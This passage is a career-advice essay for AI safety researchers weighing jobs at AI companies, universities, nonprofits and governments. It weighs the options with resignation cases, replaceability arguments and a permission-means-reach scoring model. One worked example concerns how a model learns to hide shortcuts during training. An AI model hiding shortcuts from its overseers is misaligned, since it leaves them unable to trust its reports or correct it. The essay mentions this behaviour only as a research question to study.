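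Some insiders, however, have kept their opinions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade and that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

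A change of mind isn't always a sign of bias. Carlsmith declined to promise that his views wouldn't move closer to those of his colleagues at Anthropic, since he might learn that they were right about some things. He had already published his views in detail, so he and others can check later whether he changed them because of evidence. That check will be much harder for someone who joins without first writing down what she thinks.

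### Which job, and at which company?

These arguments apply differently to different jobs. 80,000 Hours favours jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risks, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft. It warns that the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, product design and fundraising, mainly help the company grow and bring powerful AI closer. It advises people to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about the company succeeding.

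Some people defend taking a job in capabilities research for a few years to learn skills they can later use for safety. One person whom 80,000 Hours consulted pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so another researcher would add only one part in 6,000 to the field. This probably understates the effect, because an engineer helping to train a frontier model is likely to do more for AI capabilities than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument, partly because people could use it to excuse almost anything, but doesn't rule it out.

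Whether a job counts as safety or capabilities work can also change after someone is hired. Anthropic's Alignment team both studies dangers and trains Claude to be more helpful, so two people on it may have quite different effects. In 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that work done after a model's main training sped up AI less than making models bigger. That judgment is a less useful guide now that companies get large gains from reinforcement learning at the later stage. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

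The choice of company matters most in jobs that help the whole company. A good communications officer makes a careless company more successful, whereas better security against theft is useful even at a careless company. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours cited a scorecard, AI Lab Watch, that ranked Anthropic first on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. That ranking is now too old to rely on. Meta's chief scientist has since signed the petition that Zuckerberg opposed, so even a chief executive's opinion can be a poor guide to what senior researchers think.

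Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt joining some of its competitors. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like to be. But he doesn't think the decision to work there depends on whether it does, because a safety researcher can do good at a company whose overall effect is bad. He also takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about safety. They may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and some of them might be more useful at a nonprofit, in government or at another AI company.

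The people who resigned also differ in what they would want from an employer. Robinson criticised how OpenAI launches products, and a company that released models more slowly and carefully might satisfy him. Coxon left a company with a reputation for caution, and he had not seen it break its own standards. He objects to the race, so a researcher who agrees with him can't resolve that objection by joining a more careful competitor.

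### Who resigns in public, and who stays

People who resign and explain why in public are not a representative sample of their colleagues, so readers can't tell from their letters how many of those who stay share their views. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers, 40 of whom think it is reckless, and one in ten of those 40 resigns with an open letter. The public reads four letters. It would also read four if 160 of the researchers thought the company reckless but only one in 40 of them resigned with a letter.

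Those who left also had different reasons. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Hitzig's complaint gives little support to Coxon's prediction about human extinction.

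The employees who defend a company aren't a fair sample either. As 80,000 Hours points out, a company tends to employ people who believe in its decisions, and those who stop believing in them are more likely to leave. Some who stay agree with the critics, as Hubinger does, and others may keep quiet to protect their jobs.

The petition reached more people than the resignation letters did, but it still doesn't show what most employees think. In March 2026 four of the largest frontier companies had more than 11,000 employees between them. Even if all 1,171 signatories had worked at those four, they would have made up only about a tenth of the staff, and nobody knows how many of the others disagreed, hadn't seen the petition or preferred not to sign. A prospective recruit would learn much more from an anonymous survey that put the same questions to current and former safety staff, such as whether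 they had ever seen the company change a decision for safety reasons and what it had given up by doing so.

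## How can a researcher compare particular job offers?

A researcher comparing offers should start with the question she wants to answer, because an employer can be well suited to one question and poorly suited to another. She can then estimate three probabilities for each offer. Permission is the chance that the employer will let the work go ahead. Means is the chance that its money, data, computing power and model access will be enough. Reach is the chance that the result gets to people who can use it. The work succeeds only if all three conditions are met, so she multiplies the probabilities.

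Each estimate should assume that the earlier steps went well. For example, a company that has approved a sensitive study probably wants the answer, so its product team is more likely to act on the result than the company's general record suggests. The researcher also has to decide who the users of the work are. If only a regulator could fix the problem, a report that never leaves the company has not reached its user.

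### Two examples

The figures below are illustrative. The first question is whether companion chatbots harm their users, and the second is how a behaviour such as hiding shortcuts arises while a company trains its newest model.

| Question and employer | Permission | Means | Reach | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harm, company | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot harm, university | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
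| Training the newest models, company | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Training the newest models, university | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The company's lawyers may object to the chatbot study or to its publication, while a professor lacks the company's usage records.

A university researcher who wants to study a frontier model's training may not get the access they need. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a list of considerations for people weighing company jobs, counts tests of a company's safeguards and research on supervising superhuman models among the work that benefits most from being inside a company. Outsiders rarely get a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report on how evaluators can keep their test questions secret from the company they are testing. The report's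 thirty authors knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received unencrypted frontier weights to keep its questions secret. To study training, the researcher would need both the weights and copies of the model from earlier in its training.

### What would reverse each ranking

For chatbot harm, the company would outscore the university if its permission score rose from 0.3 to about 0.68. More data would not be enough, because even a perfect means score would raise the company's product only to 0.12. Smaller increases in two scores could also be enough, since permission of 0.5 and reach of 0.6 would give the company a product of 0.27. The university would fall behind if its means score dropped from 0.3 to below 0.13, perhaps because too few volunteers agreed to share their conversations.

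Comparing the products also assumes that a successful study would be equally valuable in both places, and it may not be. A company could run a randomised trial on a huge number of real users. If that trial were worth more than 2.25 times as much as the professor's study, the company would be the better choice even with the original figures.

The ranking for training research is much harder to overturn. The university's means would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.53, and no improvement in its other scores could make up the difference. The researcher could instead use the university's few chips to study how the same behaviour arises in a small model. If that put her means at 0.6, the university would score 0.49, above the company's 0.43. But readers might doubt that the finding holds for the newest models, and if that cut her reach to 0.7, the university's score would fall to 0.38.

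Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, so the arithmetic is useful mainly for showing her which one to investigate. For the chatbot study, she should find out whether the company would really allow it, and she can stop worrying about its data.

### Side effects, learning, pay and later options

The product covers only one project, not the rest of the job. A safety researcher's work might also help a company build dangerous models sooner, and that effect is hard to judge from inside. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving Anthropic partly out of doubt that the company's existence made the world better. After three months and hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, Zarkesh was surprised by how much firmer some of those doubts had become. Zarkesh had trained models to use computers and then led an infrastructure team, work that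 probably sped up model development more than a safety researcher's would. Still, a candidate can talk to people outside the company before accepting an offer.

What a researcher would learn matters too, especially early in her career. Company staff see how a frontier model is made and use models months before the public does, but confidentiality may stop them from using the details elsewhere. University researchers learn to supervise students and win grants, skills that are more useful for running a nonprofit than for training a model.

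Companies pay top AI researchers much more than universities do. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports figures from a working paper that followed about 42,000 American AI researchers. Annual pay for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Most offers are far below these figures, so a candidate should compare the actual pay in her offers, and work out how much money she needs before considering how much she would like.

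A job can also limit which jobs a researcher can get later. In the same working paper, about 70% of the researchers who moved to companies were still in companies five years later. That doesn't show they were stuck, since many were no doubt happy there. Professors can keep the option of returning by taking leave, as four academics named in Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* did. But that option is worth less to a professor who is unlikely to want to use it. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies not to return, because they would have to give up the companies' resources, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

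### Who would do the work otherwise?

So far the comparison has assumed that nobody else would do the work. Replaceability is the share of the work that another person in the job would have done anyway. Suppose the company's second choice for the training research would achieve 85% of what she would, while nobody at the university would take up her question. She would then add 0.43 × 0.15, or 0.06, at the company and 0.08 at the university. The ranking reverses in the university's favor once the second choice would achieve more than about 81% of what she would.

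Geoffrey Irving thinks this kind of reasoning should lead people to leave the companies. He led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he said that "many of them should leave and join governments", referring to safety researchers at AI companies. His main argument is that the companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government institute or a nonprofit. He thinks researchers resist this because each of them is the only person pursuing a particular agenda. He advises them to see themselves more broadly, as people who know enough about safety to advise a government on many subjects, and to expect the company to continue some of their work.

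Irving's advice was about the next person to move. He said it would probably be bad if everyone left at once, so he doesn't go as far as Bengio, who called for safety-minded staff to quit. His advice also applies more to senior people than to beginners, because he said AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. If a beginner turns AISI down, someone almost as good will probably take the job, but a senior post may stay empty. Some nonprofits also seem to be short of people. joelbkr's *Economists, mobilize* describes expert groups such as METR as being in "a frankly insane state of triage", with basic questions going unanswered.

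He also gave a reason unrelated to replaceability, which is that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. AISI found that foreign officials took research by METR or Apollo more seriously when AISI presented it alongside its own. That would raise a government job's score for reach. It also fits Irving's earlier claim in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and under-resourced.

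An applicant can't know who would be hired if they turned a job down. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that a top engineering candidate is much more skilled than the person a company would otherwise have hired. The post uses this as an argument against sending good engineers to AI companies, but the same gap would be a reason to take a job that does reduce risk. The runner-up might also care less about the danger. Whoever loses out will go somewhere else, perhaps to METR, which changes who gets hired there, and nobody can trace these effects very far.

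Irving's assumption that the company would continue the work is also doubtful for some projects. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, the company disbanded their team. A company that wants pre-release tests will hire someone else to run them, but a project it tolerated only because a valued employee insisted will probably end when that employee leaves. The company research with the lowest permission scores may therefore be the least replaceable.

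A researcher can try several estimates of how much of the work the runner-up for a job could do. If she would make the same choice at 20%, 50% and 80%, she doesn't need a better estimate. If not, she can ask the hiring manager how long the post has been open and what will happen to the project if she says no.

### Reasons behind four real choices

David Krueger took a tenure-track post at Cambridge and explained why in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021). Rowan Zellers turned down every academic offer in 2022 to join OpenAI, and gave his reasons in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier defended staying at Stanford and the University of Texas in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). Only Krueger was choosing where to work on catastrophic risk from AI, but most of the reasons apply to safety research too.

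Zellers's main reason for avoiding universities was the cost of research, and it is stronger now than it was in 2022. Building one of Zellers's systems, which combine language and vision, could take years of students' time and more than $100,000 in computing, yet yield few papers for a tenure committee to count. Zellers also feared that by the tenure decision, seven years later, no academics would be left in the area to care about the results. According to 爱范儿, academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine learning models on their own in the early 2010s, and fewer than 10% in the 2020s. The cost of computing is a good reason to avoid universities for research on the newest models, but it hardly matters for a study of lonely chatbot users.

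Another of Zellers's reasons is weaker now. Zellers wrote that freedom at a company requires a researcher's interests to align with the product, and that this seemed to be the case at OpenAI. But OpenAI had a much smaller business to protect in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and former staff have since described tighter control over publishing. A candidate today would have to check whether her own project aligns with the company's product, and ask what would happen to the project if the product changed.

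Krueger gave mentoring as a reason for choosing a university. He guessed that he could produce about ten new researchers in five years as a professor and about three in a company. One commenter replied that good research attracts more people to a field than mentoring does, because it opens up problems for them to work on. In 2022, about 71% of new AI PhD graduates joined companies and 20% joined universities, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by 爱范儿. At those rates, about seven of Krueger's ten researchers would join companies. Mentoring is therefore still a reason to choose a university for someone who wants more safety researchers anywhere, but a weaker one for someone who wants more of them to be independent.

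Krueger, Chandar and Frazier all give independence as a reason to work outside the companies. Krueger expected that reducing the risk might take radical government action against the companies' business, which they would hardly let their employees campaign for. Chandar and Frazier worry that as professors and students leave, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. They call the growing concentration of knowledge inside the companies the "Silicon Tower". Like Irving's advice, their case gets stronger as more people do the opposite, because each independent expert who stays is harder to replace.

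That argument supports staying out of the companies more than it supports choosing a university. A commenter on Krueger's post asked whether there should be a "something else" category. There is one now, and Transformer reports that nonprofits doing safety research are better resourced and faster than universities. joelbkr complains that academia is "dropping the ball" on the economics of AI. Someone who accepts everything Chandar and Frazier say could reasonably choose a nonprofit such as METR over a university.

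The biggest disagreement is about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Krueger thought a university was clearly better unless one was quite confident that it would arrive within about five to ten years. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, before a doctorate begun today would be finished. Anyone who shares his forecast can't use Krueger's argument for starting an academic career, although an established professor already has students and a public voice. But Krueger was pessimistic about the outcome if AI came that soon, so he thought it might make sense to plan for the slower case, in which his work had more chance of helping. That reasoning still makes sense for people who think the two cases are about equally likely, but less so for people who think the slower one is very unlikely.

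The personal reasons are the most convincing. Krueger didn't like coding much, preferred managing and giving talks, and didn't want a boss. Zellers liked to concentrate on one problem, dreaded a professor's many small duties, and wanted a city where both partners would be happy. Irving left AISI because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. Work preferences also affect the research, because a professor who hates managing people will probably make poor use of students.

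### Questions to ask before accepting

| Subject | Company | University | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rights | Who can block a paper, and how long did the last five reviews take? | Must a funder or company partner approve my papers? | Can a company we evaluate remove findings from our reports? | How much of this team's work is public, and who decides? |
| Computing power | How much does this team control, and who can take it back? | How many chips can I use, and who pays for more? | Who provides our model access, and can they withdraw it? | Which models and machines can I use before I have clearance? |
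| Length of funding | How long has the company committed to this team's headcount? | Which grants pay for me and my students, and when do they end? | How long could we pay salaries if the largest funder left? | Does the budget run past the next election or spending review? |
| Who can stop a project | Which safety projects has management stopped, and why? | Can my supervisor or department make me change subject? | Do I need the funder's permission to change direction? | Can a minister or a new director end this work? |
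| Terms on leaving | What can I say afterwards, and what happens to my equity? | Can I take my data and grants with me? | Can I continue the project somewhere else? | Which information stays secret, and are there limits on my next job? |

Questions about past cases are the most useful. A manager can sincerely say that the company supports open research, but will find it harder to be vague about how it handled the last paper that embarrassed the company. It also helps to ask someone who has left the team the same questions, and to ask for important promises in writing, with the name of the person who has the power to keep them. Even then, the company may not keep its promises. OpenAI reportedly did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged.

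She will rarely be able to negotiate everything, so she should focus on the answer that could change her ranking, which for the chatbot study is the one about permission. If the company agreed in writing that only its privacy staff could stop the project, and only to protect users' data, she might raise her estimate for permission from 0.3 to 0.7. The company would then score 0.25 and the university 0.24, so she would have to choose based on pay, location and what she wanted to do next.
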